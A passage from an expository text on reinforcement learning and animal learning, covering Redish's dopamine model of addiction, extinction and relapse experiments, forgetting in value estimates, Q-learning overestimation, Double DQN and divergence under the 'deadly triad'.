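The value keeps growing only because δ can never be less than D when the drug arrives. Without this minimum, the extra dopamine would act like a slightly larger reward, and the value would settle at 1.025, where the error would again be 0. Supporting the model therefore requires evidence that the drug releases dopamine and that this dopamine keeps raising the value after the user has learned to predict the drug.

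Redish used the model to explain why drug users become less sensitive to price. As the drug's value grows, a fixed cost matters less relative to it, whereas the cost of food stays the same relative to food's value. His simulated users could still choose another reward if it was large enough, but the amount needed increased with experience of the drug. He suggested that this might explain why treatment programmes that pay people not to take drugs have some success, and predicted that payment would work best early in drug use.

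He doubted that the value really grows without limit, since the body adapts to drugs. In another version, each dose reduced the effect of dopamine by 1 per cent. All the values then stayed finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar.

The model also predicts two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Redish cited an experiment in which both a cocaine cue and cocaine increased dopamine in rats. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (2021), he added that a later study had found the two increases in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, so a single signal with two peaks is too simple a description.

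### Blocking with cocaine

Redish's clearest prediction was that blocking should not occur with drugs. In his model, cocaine produces a positive prediction error even when an old cue fully predicts it, so the animal should still learn about a new cue. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* and found that blocking did occur.

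That result is stronger evidence against the model if D is large than if D is small. If D is 0.025 and α is 0.1, a new cue beside a fully trained one gains only 0.02 in eight trials, whereas two new cues trained together would each gain about 0.43. Blocking would therefore look almost complete even if the model were correct.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues avoids this problem. Rats learned to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine. The experimenters then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. In Redish's model, any dose produces a positive error, so the remaining lever should still have gained value, however small D was. Instead, the rats pressed less after getting smaller doses than expected, which suggests that a drug can produce a negative error.

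Redish replied that most animals that take drugs never lose control of their use, so the model may apply only to a minority. He pointed to a study by Jaffe and colleagues in which all the rats showed blocking with food and most showed it with nicotine, but the rats that responded most strongly to nicotine did not. This fits his prediction, but the original explanation was that the drug itself releases dopamine, which should happen in every rat. The theory now also has to explain why only some rats learn from the drug without limit.

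Dezfouli and colleagues changed the model instead. In *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009), they assumed that long drug use raises the level of reward the brain treats as normal. Their version allows blocking with cocaine and explains why users become more impulsive about other rewards.

A more direct test compares dopamine responses to drug cues and food cues. In *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025) trained rats with one tone that came before sugar water and another that came with an infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. They recorded from 21 dopamine neurons and found no significant difference between the responses to the two tones. Yet in a later test, rats worked harder for the same dose of the drug than for the sugar.

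Rats given the opioid also had stronger dopamine responses to the sugar tone, and even to a tone that predicted nothing, than rats never given it. The drug seems to have increased responses to cues in general. In a second experiment, which compared water alone with water plus the opioid, responses to the two cues were again similar. A small difference could have gone unnoticed with so few neurons, but the large, selective increase that the runaway model implies should have been visible.

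Rats also do not always treat a drug as the more valuable reward. Redish describes experiments in which rats would press a lever more times for cocaine than for saccharin, but chose saccharin when offered both. A single value that grew with every dose would not easily explain both results.

Runaway growth would also do little to explain relapse. Once the drug stops coming, D is 0 and the cue's value falls like any other. With α at 0.1, a cue worth 2 needs only about seven more unrewarded presentations than a cue worth 1 to fall to the same level. Fading may be slower in the brain, for food as well as drugs, because dopamine firing can rise far above its usual rate but drop only a little below it. Redish thought that simple TD decay described extinction poorly, especially the return of responses that had apparently disappeared.

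## Extinction that leaves the first learning in place, from 1993

In temporal-difference learning, as in the simpler update rule, each unrewarded cue erases some of the stored value, so long extinction leaves almost nothing of the original training. But animals behave as though much of that training survives. A response that has disappeared can return without any new pairing of cue and reward.

### Four ways a response returns

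An extinguished response can return with time alone. After a break of minutes to hours, Pavlov's dogs salivated again at a metronome that had stopped making them salivate. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, cite work in which rats still showed this spontaneous recovery after more than a hundred rounds of extinction. The recovered response is stronger after a longer break and weaker with each further round of extinction.

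A change of place can have the same effect, which psychologists call renewal. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck a key for food in a box with a tan wall, then stops pecking when the wall is green and no food comes. If the wall turns tan again, the pigeon starts pecking again. This is ABA renewal, named after the order of the places. In one experiment, rats learned to fear a sound and then lost that fear in the same box, but they froze in fear when they heard the sound in a new box. Leaving the place of extinction was enough to bring the fear back, even without a return to an earlier place.

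In reinstatement, the reward or shock arrives without the cue, and the old response returns. Rats that had stopped pressing a lever for cocaine started again after one injection they had not pressed for. Gershman, Jones and colleagues measured the effect with shock in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013). Eight rats heard a tone three times, each time with a shock, and the next day heard it 24 times without one. During the last four tones they froze 13 per cent of the time. A day later they got two shocks without the tone, and the day after that they froze for 54 per cent of the tone. They also froze more than some other rats before the tone came on, so part of the increase was probably fear of the box.

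In rapid relearning, an animal learns the response faster the second time, once the reward is back. This effect is harder to interpret than the other three because the animal is also learning something new during the test. In experiments with food that Bouton and colleagues published in 2004, animals relearned more slowly if the reward had become rarer over several sessions than if it had stopped abruptly.

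### What one stored value predicts

If a click has a value of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, thirty clicks without food bring the value down to 0.04. The rat hears no clicks during a month in its home cage, so the value is still 0.04 when it returns. The rule therefore predicts no spontaneous recovery. It also predicts no rapid relearning, because a rat starting from 0.04 needs seven pairings to get above 0.5, the same number as a rat that has never heard the click.

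The Rescorla-Wagner rule can produce ABA renewal if the box counts as a cue. Suppose the click is worth 1 and a green box is worth 0. When no food follows, both lose the same amount, until the click is worth 0.5 and the box −0.5. The total is 0, so the rat stops responding, but the click is still worth 0.5 anywhere else because the green box, as an inhibitor, protected it from full extinction. The rule does not explain why fear returned in a new box after training and extinction in the same one. In that case, the box and the sound share the value during training and both fall to 0 during extinction, so the sound has no value in the new box. The rule also does not explain spontaneous recovery in an unchanged box.

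Pavlov proposed that extinction builds up inhibition, which is less stable than the original learning. If the original learning has a strength of 1 and the inhibition −1, the response is 0. If half the inhibition wears off overnight, the response rises to 0.5. This explains spontaneous recovery, but not why a pigeon would start pecking again as soon as the wall changed colour.

### Bouton's context account

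The psychologist Mark Bouton argued in 1993 that an extinguished cue has two meanings. For example, a rat learns that a tone brings a shock and, later, that it brings nothing. Both memories survive, and the context determines which one the rat uses. The memory of extinction depends more on its context than the first memory does, so in a new place the rat usually expects the shock again.

This difference may arise because animals pay little attention to their surroundings while their predictions are right. When the shock fails to arrive, the prediction error makes the rat look for a reason and start learning about the box. Anselme and Güntürkün cite an experiment in which pigeons showed the strongest renewal for cues whose extinction began close to the change of context, and none for cues whose extinction began far from it.

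Bouton treated time as part of the context, so an animal that learned last week that the cue brings nothing is now, in a sense, in a different context. This explains spontaneous recovery and renewal in the same way, but it makes the account hard to refute. An experimenter can see that a wall has changed colour, but has no separate way to tell when enough time has passed to count as a new context. The only evidence that time has changed the context is the return of the response, so the account fits whether the response returns or not.

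### When the learner decides that the situation is new

A designer normally gives a temporal-difference learner its list of situations. Redish, who also built the runaway model of addiction, and his colleagues proposed in 2007 that an animal has to work out the list for itself. In their model, when predicted rewards keep failing to arrive, the learner classifies the situation as a new one and gives it a new value estimate. Unrewarded trials then lower only the new estimate and leave the old one unchanged.

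In 2010 Gershman, Blei and Niv treated the same problem as statistical inference. In their model, hidden or "latent" causes produce what the learner observes. The learner infers whether the current trial came from a familiar cause or a new one, based on how much the trial resembles earlier ones. In an extinction experiment, a learner that infers a new cause is correct, because the experimenter has changed the procedure.

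A much simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose food has followed a buzzer 95 per cent of the time. When the food stops, the rat thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a new cause has taken over, and it treats all rates of food under that cause as equally likely. The chance of n buzzers in a row without food is then 0.05ⁿ under the old cause and 1/(n + 1) under the new one. The probability of a new cause is 34 per cent after one such buzzer, 88 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three.

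When food has followed only one buzzer in ten, buzzers without food are normal under the old cause. The probability of a new cause therefore stays below 3 per cent for the first twenty buzzers without food and passes 50 per cent only at the sixty-ninth. This may be why Zimmerman's rats kept pressing for a buzzer that had rarely brought water, which the simple update rule could not explain. Redish's model also produces this persistence if the learner uses the time since the last reward to tell situations apart.

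Once the learner has two causes, it can store a value of 1 with the old one and 0 with the new one. Its prediction is the average of these values, weighted by how likely it thinks each cause is. In a later model by Cochran and Cisler (2019), the learner tends to assume that the latest cause is still active, but this tendency fades with time away from the experiment. If the learner is sure the new cause is active at the end of extinction, but thinks the two equally likely a few weeks later, its prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, producing spontaneous recovery without a change in either stored value.

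The other three effects have similar explanations. A familiar box or a free reward is evidence that the old cause is active. Relearning is quick because the learner only has to update its belief about which cause is active, which takes a few trials, rather than build up a value from nothing.

The two models also predict when extinction should erase the original learning. If a trial differs only slightly from what the learner expects from the old cause, that cause is still the best explanation, and the learner corrects the old value rather than forming a new memory, as it would after a large error. An experimenter should therefore be able to weaken the original fear by withdrawing the shock in small steps.

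### Withdrawing the shock gradually

Gershman and colleagues tested this by making the shock rarer. After the three pairings of tone and shock, all the rats heard 24 more tones. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got shocks with tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the gaps between them grew. A reverse group also got five shocks, with tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the gaps shrank. None of the rats got shocks with the last nine tones. The table shows how much of the tone the rats spent frozen.

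| Group | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction (other rats) | After two free shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24% | 28% | 13% | 54% |
| Gradual | 30% | 22% | 26% | 32% |
| Reverse | 27% | 34% | 23% | 56% |

The gradual group had the least fear in both later tests. The reverse group got as many shocks during extinction, so the number of shocks cannot explain the result. After 30 days, though, the difference between the gradual and standard groups was small, partly because fear in the standard group had barely recovered. The benefit was also slow to appear. In *Corrigendum* (2021), Gershman, Jones and colleagues removed one rat from the analysis and reported that freezing had risen by the day after extinction in both groups that got extra shocks, but not in the standard group.

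In an older experiment, Kehoe and White gradually weakened the stimulus that made rabbits close their inner eyelid, but the learned response still recovered between sessions. Gershman and colleagues suggested that one of the steps might have seemed abrupt to the animals, even though the stimulus weakened steadily.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, also weakened the shock and did find a benefit. They gave rats four pairings of a tone with a shock of 0.8 milliamps. Over the next three days, one group heard the tone alone. The other group heard the tone with a shock of 0.4 milliamps on the first day, 0.2 on the second and 0.1 on the third. Both groups then heard the tone alone for two days and ended up about equally afraid of it. Two weeks later, the group that had received the weakening shocks froze less than the other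 (p = 0.043).

In a second experiment, with eight rats in each group, the groups did not differ significantly after two weeks. But after one unsignaled shock, the gradual group again froze less than the standard group (p = 0.033).

The order of the shocks seems to matter, as the theory predicts. In two further experiments, rats that got the same shocks in a scrambled order did not show the benefit, and neither did rats that got only the weakest shock each time. These results count against the idea that the weak shocks simply taught the rats that shocks were not so bad.

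Two other experiments showed limits to gradual extinction. When it took place in a different box from the original training, more fear came back than after standard extinction. When it began 21 days after training instead of one day, it had no advantage. The models of Redish and Gershman can accommodate the result with the different box, because a change of place can itself suggest a new situation. The Cochran-Cisler model, which Kennedy and colleagues had used to predict their results, does not accommodate it.

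The reviewers whose comments appear with *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain* admired the experiments but had doubts. One thought readers might see the inconsistent results as a substantial weakness. The team had pooled the data from all six experiments and found that less fear returned after gradual extinction. Another wanted independent evidence that a weaker shock causes a smaller prediction error than no shock, and that the weak shocks had made shock less unpleasant in the experiment designed to test that.

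Kennedy and colleagues replied that comparing prediction errors in the usual way would require giving both treatments to the same rat, and that the large errors from one treatment would then interfere with the other. They relied instead on the close match between their results and the Cochran-Cisler simulations. This is close to circular, because the experiments were meant to test the model. The model also did not predict what happened in the different box. The evidence that gradual extinction reduces the return of fear is fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that it does so because the prediction errors are small.

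Another finding suggests that timing matters as well as the size of the error. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, fear returns less if the experimenter presents the cue once on its own, 10 to 60 minutes before extinction begins. The benefit disappears if the gap is six hours. With the shorter gap, it was still detectable in people a year later. The single reminder should cause as large an error as the first trial of ordinary extinction, so a rule based only on error size would not predict this benefit. Several teams have replicated the effect, but others dispute how general it is.

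### Relapse as a way of searching

Anselme and Güntürkün ask why animals evolved to keep old responses. A rat that tries the lever again the next day in a laboratory box is wasting its effort, but in the wild, flowers refill with nectar and prey returns to places it has fled. Bumblebees and hummingbirds remember how long ago they visited a flower and time their next visit accordingly. An animal that erased the value of every empty feeding place would have to rediscover each one when the food came back.

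On this view, a single free pellet reinstates searching because food in the wild comes in patches, so one item suggests more nearby. This is a plausible reason why recovery might be useful, but it rests largely on a resemblance between foraging in the wild and recovery in the laboratory. A bumblebee that returns to a refilled flower, for example, may have learned how long refilling takes rather than recovered an extinguished response. Anselme and Güntürkün themselves say that the evidence for ABA renewal in nature is not so clear.

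The same tendency can lead to relapse after exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly meets a feared object without coming to harm, much as in extinction. About 19 to 62 per cent of patients who benefit at first later relapse, often because they meet the object in surroundings unlike those of the therapy.

Anselme and Güntürkün also describe a simulated animal that showed ABA renewal, although nobody had programmed it to do so or told it that the context had changed. A deep neural network controlled it and learned partly from experience replay, or training again on stored records of earlier events. Renewal did not occur without replay. Replaying rewarded trials from the first context may have kept their value up while the network learned about the second. If so, renewal does not require a separate memory for each context, because one set of weights can store both lessons if something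 keeps refreshing the older one.

### Does a click regain its power?

These experiments mostly measured fear of a cue, or work for food or a drug, and did not test whether an extinguished cue becomes rewarding again. Researchers have hardly tested renewal with conditioned reinforcers, and Rigoli notes that nobody has yet systematically studied the extinction of these reinforcers.

An experimenter could pair a click with food in one box and then play the click alone in another until the rats stopped going to the food tray. Half the rats would then get a new lever in the first box and half would get it in the second, and pressing it would produce only the click. Rats might press more in one box for reasons unrelated to the click, so the experiment would also need control rats whose click had never come with food. If the click had kept its value, the trained rats tested in the first box should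 press more than those tested in the second, and this difference should be larger than the one between the control rats in the two boxes.

Renewal would change how we interpret Skinner's experiment, because it would suggest that the click still had much of its value while his rats were pressing less and less for it.

### Fading through disuse

A value might also fade because the learner forgets it, without any unrewarded trials. The simplest rule for this moves every unused estimate a little way towards a default:

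V becomes V + f(m − V).

Here f is the forgetting rate and m is the default value, which the learner assumes when it knows nothing. With f at 0.3 and m at 0.5, an unused value of 0.9 falls to 0.78 after one trial and to 0.64 after three. An unused value of 0.2 rises to 0.29 after one trial and to 0.40 after three, so a bad option gains value when it goes unused, which never happens in extinction.

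Toyama, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning With Parsimonious Computation and a Forgetting Process*, tested this rule on 29 students. Each student made 253 choices between pairs of rockets. Each rocket led to one of two aliens, which gave 1 to 9 points, and these amounts drifted over the session. The researchers fitted several learning models to the choices and compared them with the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models.

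| Values of unchosen rockets | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Stay the same | 7,184 |
| Decay towards 0 | 6,931 |
| Decay towards 0.5 | 6,457 |
| Decay towards a default fitted to each person | 6,469 |

Adding decay greatly improved the model's fit, and the choice of the default value that learned values decayed toward mattered as much as the decay itself. The typical forgetting rate in the best model was 0.30. Toyama and colleagues compared the model with a fitted default to one without forgetting, and the model with forgetting better fit the choices of 27 of the 29 students.

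However, the students may not have forgotten anything. A student who remembered the last payment perfectly but expected it to be out of date would make similar choices. Each alien's average stayed between a quarter and three quarters of the scale, so 0.5 was a sensible guess for one the student had not visited lately. Adding decay also changed the habit that the model implied, from a slight tendency to switch rockets to a slight tendency to repeat the last choice.

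A forgetting rate of 0.30 per trial can't apply to learned values in general. Kennedy's second experiment included rats that had only one session of the tone alone, and two weeks later they were still clearly more afraid of the tone than the other rats were. If values decay through disuse, the rate must differ greatly between tasks.

Even slow decay has a consequence while rewards continue. Morita and Kato (2014), in *Striatal dopamine ramping may indicate flexible reinforcement learning with forgetting*, worked out what happens if a value loses a fraction d between one reward and the next. For a reward of 1, the value just before each reward settles at

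V = α(1 − d) / [1 − (1 − d)(1 − α)].

With α at 0.1 and a decay of 2 per cent, the value settles at 0.098 / 0.118, or about 0.83. The reward therefore still produces an error of 0.17, even after thousands of trials. On each trial, a tenth of that error raises the value to nearly 0.85, replacing what the learner forgot since the last trial, and decay takes it back to 0.83 before the next.

| Decay between rewards | Settled value, α = 0.1 | Lasting error, α = 0.1 | Settled value, α = 0.01 | Lasting error, α = 0.01 |
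|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

A low learning rate protects a value from extinction, but it is harmful here because learning can't keep up with the decay. With 2 per cent decay and a learning rate (α) of 0.01, the learned value never rises above about a third of the true value.

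Dopamine neurons in Schultz's monkeys showed no clear response to fully predicted juice, which roughly limits how much decay there could have been in that task. A lasting error of 0.17 might have produced a small burst, but an error of 0.01 would have been too small to detect. In other tasks, dopamine stays raised as an animal approaches a familiar reward, and Morita and Kato proposed decay as one explanation.

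Kato and Morita (2016), in *Forgetting in Reinforcement Learning Links Sustained Dopamine Signals to Motivation*, argued that forgetting could even make an animal faster. Their simulated animal passed through seven places to reach a reward and chose at each step whether to go on or stay put. Without decay, it was quick at first but later slowed. Staying put only delayed the reward, so after many trials both choices had values near 1 and the animal had little reason to prefer going on. With a decay of 1 or 2 per cent at each step, the value of staying faded because the animal rarely chose it, while the value of going on kept being renewed, so the animal stayed quick.

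The simulation may also explain why drugs that block dopamine slow down well-trained animals. In the model with decay, prediction errors continue after training and maintain the values, so the values fall when a drug blocks the error signal. If a trained animal made no prediction errors, the drug should have little effect. But dopamine may also affect effort directly, and the two explanations predict different timing. With a decay of 1 per cent per step, values take 69 steps to halve, which is up to about ten trials. An animal slowed by decaying values should start at nearly its normal speed and get slower from trial to trial, whereas a direct loss of effort should show on the first trial.

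## Value estimates that grow without new reward, 1993 to 2016

Forgetting only moves a value towards a default, but a reinforcement-learning program's estimates can also move far from the truth while the rewards stay the same. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates makes the program overestimate values. Sharing a weight between several estimates can make them grow without limit.

### The highest of ten noisy estimates

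Many programs store a value for each action in a situation instead of one value for the whole situation. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, updates these values by assuming that the program will take the best action next. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γ × (highest action value in the next situation) − (value of the action just taken).

Suppose the next situation offers ten actions, all worth 0. The program's estimates are right on average, but each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is nearly always too high, and on average it is 1.54. The program therefore updates its estimate for the earlier action as if a reward of 1.54 lay ahead, when there is none. With two actions the average is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

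Because of bootstrapping, the excess also spreads to earlier situations, and each of them adds its own. If every situation offers ten such actions and γ is 0.9, the excess b settles where

b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54),

which gives about 13.9. With γ at 0.99 it is about 152. These figures assume that the random errors stay the same size, whereas they usually shrink as the program learns.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse this problem. They showed that if errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε and n actions are equally good, the update is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. The excess is smaller if one action is clearly best. They expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, than in games with only a few good moves.

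Even a small overestimate can reverse the ranking of two situations. Suppose a robot has five equally good actions in a situation worth 1, and each estimate is wrong by up to 0.1 either way. The highest estimate is then 1.067 on average. With γ at 0.95, the situation one step further from the goal should be worth 0.95, but the update moves its value towards 1.013. Because that is more than 1, the robot may come to prefer moving away from the goal.

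Thrun and Schwartz tested this with a simulated robot that got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for hitting an obstacle. With their best learning method, the robot failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. With one of the weaker methods, the estimated values were often too high by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1.

### Choosing with one set of estimates and scoring with another

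Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), showed that the problem can occur even when every action has its own entry in a table. His example was a roulette player who could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses about five cents on average. After 100,000 updates to each action, Q-learning valued each bet at about $22.65, so a player following these estimates would have kept betting.

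That test used a learning rate of 1/n, so the early targets, which were far too high, probably kept the average up for a long time. When van Hasselt used a learning rate that shrinks more slowly, the values fell to about $9.60, still much too high.

His solution was to keep two sets of estimates, A and B, and train each on different experiences. When the program updates A, it uses A to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from B. In the example with ten worthless actions, A's highest estimate is 1.54 on average. B's estimate for the same action is 0 on average, because B's errors are independent of A's choice.

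This method can underestimate values when the actions are not equally good. The table compares the two methods when each estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1.

| True values of the actions | True value of the best | Highest of one set | Chosen by A, valued by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten actions worth 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| One worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.76 |

In the second row, A picks the worse action 24 per cent of the time, so B's average is 0.76, slightly further from the true value than 1.20. Double Q-learning can therefore be less accurate on a single update, but it removes the steady upward bias that builds up over many updates. Van Hasselt proved that when the values are stored in a table, it eventually reaches the correct ones under much the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning.

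### Overestimation in Atari games

By 2015, researchers at DeepMind had built the deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015; published at a conference in 2016) compared DQN's value estimates with the rewards it then collected, and found the estimates too high in all 49 games tested.

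They also proved that overestimation does not require random errors. If the estimates for m equally good actions average to the true value but have a mean squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With ten actions and C equal to 1, the overestimate is at least a third. A network that fits some situations badly can therefore overestimate values even in a game with no element of chance.

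Overestimation does no harm if it raises all values equally, because the best action still has the highest value. DQN played Pong perfectly with slightly inflated values. But in the games Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell just as its estimates rose sharply.

DQN already kept an older copy of its network to steady training. In Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues used the current network to choose the next action and the older copy to estimate its value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7 and the mean from 241.1 to 330.3. The score on Road Runner rose from 233 to 617, but the score on Centipede fell from 63 to 21.

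### A shared weight that runs away

The other problem can occur even without a choice between actions or any noise. Suppose one situation always leads to a second, and neither brings any reward. The program uses a single weight, w, to estimate the first situation's value as w and the second's as 2w. The correct weight is 0, but w starts at 1.

With γ at 0.9, the prediction error for the first situation is

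δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w.

With α at 0.1, the update adds 0.08w to the weight, which multiplies it by 1.08. The update also raises the value of the second situation, and therefore the target, so the next error is larger. If the program updates only the first situation, w reaches 46.9 after 50 updates and about 2,200 after 100. The weight keeps growing in this way whenever γ is above 0.5.

This growth comes from combining shared weights, bootstrapping, and data from another policy (a rule for choosing actions), a combination that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto called the "deadly triad". In this example, removing any one of the three stops the growth.

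- If each situation has its own table entry, the second stays at 2 and the first rises to 1.8 and stops. Both values are wrong, but they do not run away.
- If the program waits for the actual total reward instead of bootstrapping, the error is 0 − w. Each update multiplies w by 0.9, and after 50 updates it is about 0.005.
- If the program learns from its own path, it also updates the second situation. Suppose it stays there for ten unrewarded steps after each visit to the first. Each of those steps multiplies w by 0.96, so a full pass multiplies it by about 0.72 and w shrinks to 0.

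The third ingredient is common in practice. Q-learning learns about the best action even when the program takes another one, and DQN also trains on records of games it played under older policies. As a result, the program may use a value in its targets much more often than it corrects that value.

### What the proofs cover

Baird's *Residual Algorithms* (1995) gave a small example of this kind that researchers still use to test new methods. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* (1997) showed when such growth can happen. It covered temporal-difference learning with values that are weighted sums of fixed features, as in the noughts-and-crosses program. The weights settle if the program updates situations as often as they naturally occur. For the simplest version of the method, the remaining error is then at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any weights could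 give, which is ten times when γ is 0.9.

They also proved that for any other pattern of updates, some task and set of features will make the values diverge. So nothing in general prevents a program with the three ingredients from diverging, though not every such program will.

The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. In a shorter account of the work, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a specially built nonlinear function whose values diverge even when the program learns from its own path. They called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether an ordinary neural network could do the same. Divergence therefore requires all three ingredients only when the values are weighted sums of fixed features.

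Their guarantee also assumes a fixed policy, but a program that is learning to act keeps changing its policy. Gordon showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of one common method that learns from its own choices may then keep oscillating but cannot grow without limit.

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces divergence to the lack of a fixed target. In ordinary training, a network reduces its error against fixed answers, but here each update also changes the answers. Some later methods, known as gradient temporal-difference learning, avoid this. Yao (2023), in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, credits them with removing the divergence in Baird's example. However, few people had adopted such methods for deep networks by 2018.

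### Frozen target networks

DQN computes the next situation's value with an older copy of its network, called the target network. The program replaces it with a fresh copy of the main network every 10,000 steps. Between replacements, the target network's value estimates stay fixed while the main network learns.

In the example with w and 2w, let w′ be the frozen weight. Each update moves w a tenth of the remaining distance towards 1.8w′, so w can't grow past 1.8w′ while w′ stays fixed. But the next copy makes w′ larger, and w starts growing again.

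| Updates | No frozen copy | New copy every 10 updates | New copy every 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 66 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 4.8 million | 4,400 | 10.4 |

A target network therefore slows divergence but does not prevent it. Copying the weights less often slows divergence further, but it also means that a real change in reward takes longer to spread to the program's other value estimates.

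### How often values run away in practice

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could be above 100 and any higher estimate had to be wrong.

Value estimates did not grow without limit in any of the more than 57,000 runs. But they went above 100 at some point in 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning, compared with about 10 per cent of the runs with the double method and a target network. Estimates often rose past a million and then fell back below 100.

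The researchers also tried a version that reduced overestimation but took its values from the network being trained instead of a frozen copy. Its value estimates went above 100 in 33 per cent of runs. Overestimation and moving targets therefore both seem to contribute to the instability, although the Double DQN work had attributed it to overestimation alone.

Other results mostly fitted the theory. Plain Q-learning's value estimates went above 100 in 94 per cent of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in only 21 per cent when it first collected ten steps of actual reward. Replaying surprising experiences more often, which takes the data further from the program's own path, raised the rate from 52 to 77 per cent. However, larger networks went above 100 more often than small ones under plain Q-learning (67 against 53 per cent), although the researchers had expected them to behave more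 like tables.

A small change to the example with w and 2w may show why the values came back down. When the researchers added a second adjustable weight, both values first grew and then settled at 0. A deep network has many more weights it can use to correct itself, but the similarity does not prove that it recovers in the same way.

Runs with impossible values tended to score worse, but some with values around 1,000 scored reasonably well, presumably because the values still ranked the actions roughly correctly. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual training for DQN, so the study cannot rule out problems later in training.

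### Fixes since then

In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) designed a method that stayed stable without a target network and did well on standard simulated control tasks, so target networks are only one of several ways to keep learning stable.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to a weakness in Double DQN. Its second set of estimates is only an older copy of the first, so the two share many errors. With ten worthless actions and normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors leaves half of the 1.54 bias. Right after each copy, the correlation is 1 and the full bias returns.

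Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two value functions, each of which learned from the other's estimates. The functions shared most of a network but had separate outputs and used different batches of experience. This method beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. Double DQN, a standard remedy for overestimation, thus still had part of the problem three decades after researchers identified it in 1993. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, also still warns that the three ingredients together can cause divergence.

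### Looking for the same effects in animals

All of these results come from programs, and none shows that either effect occurs in a brain. Van Hasselt compares overestimation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overrates an object tends to win it and pay too much. The winner's curse affects human decisions and has the same statistical cause, but it isn't evidence of how brains store value.

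Redish's model of addiction also has a value that grows without limit, but it grows because each dose of the drug adds an error. The weight in the example above grows without any reward or drug. Animals generalise between similar cues, and the temporal-difference account of dopamine implies that they bootstrap, so they may meet some of the conditions for divergence. But neurons have a maximum firing rate, which would probably stop a value from growing for long.

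Overestimation would be easier to test. An experimenter could let rats choose between a room with one lever and a room with ten, with every lever delivering a reward equally often. A learner that relies on its highest estimate should at first prefer the room with ten levers, then lose that preference as its estimates become more accurate. If rats instead like having more options, the preference should last.

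## How one update changes other values in deep networks, since 2013

Every time a program updates one estimate in a value network, other estimates change too, because they share weights. Runaway growth is an extreme case of this. Since DeepMind first described DQN in 2013, researchers have measured how far these side effects spread and when they do harm.

### The gradient-overlap formula

The gradient of a value estimate, written ∇V(s), lists how much the estimate for situation s would change for a small change in each weight. An update at s changes the weights by αδ∇V(s), where δ is the prediction error. The estimate for another situation, s′, therefore changes by about

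αδ × ∇V(s) · ∇V(s′).

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The formula is exact when the estimate is a weighted sum of features, but approximate for a neural network because the network's gradients change along with its weights.

For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of features. Suppose s has the features (1, 1, 0) and s′ has (0, 1, 1), like the two noughts-and-crosses positions that both held the centre. The dot product of s with itself is 2, and with s′ it is 1, so an update at s changes the value of s′ half as much as the value of s. If the two had no features in common, the value of s′ would not change, as in a table.

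The overlap determines how far an update spreads. If the estimate for s′ was also too low, the upward change is useful generalization, because the program has improved an estimate without visiting the situation. If the estimate was already correct or too high, the same change makes it less accurate.

### Why replaying old experience helps

Suppose the true value of s is 1 and the true value of s′ is 0, and both estimates start at 0. The table shows the estimates after different sequences of updates, with α = 0.1.

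| Updates | Estimate for s | Estimate for s′ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at s | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 20 at s, then 20 at s′ | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| s and s′ in turn, 20 each | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The weights can represent both correct values, so the damage in the second row comes from the order of the updates. An agent that learns only from its latest experience tends to make updates in this order, because successive moments in a game look alike and the agent may stay in one part of the game for a long time.

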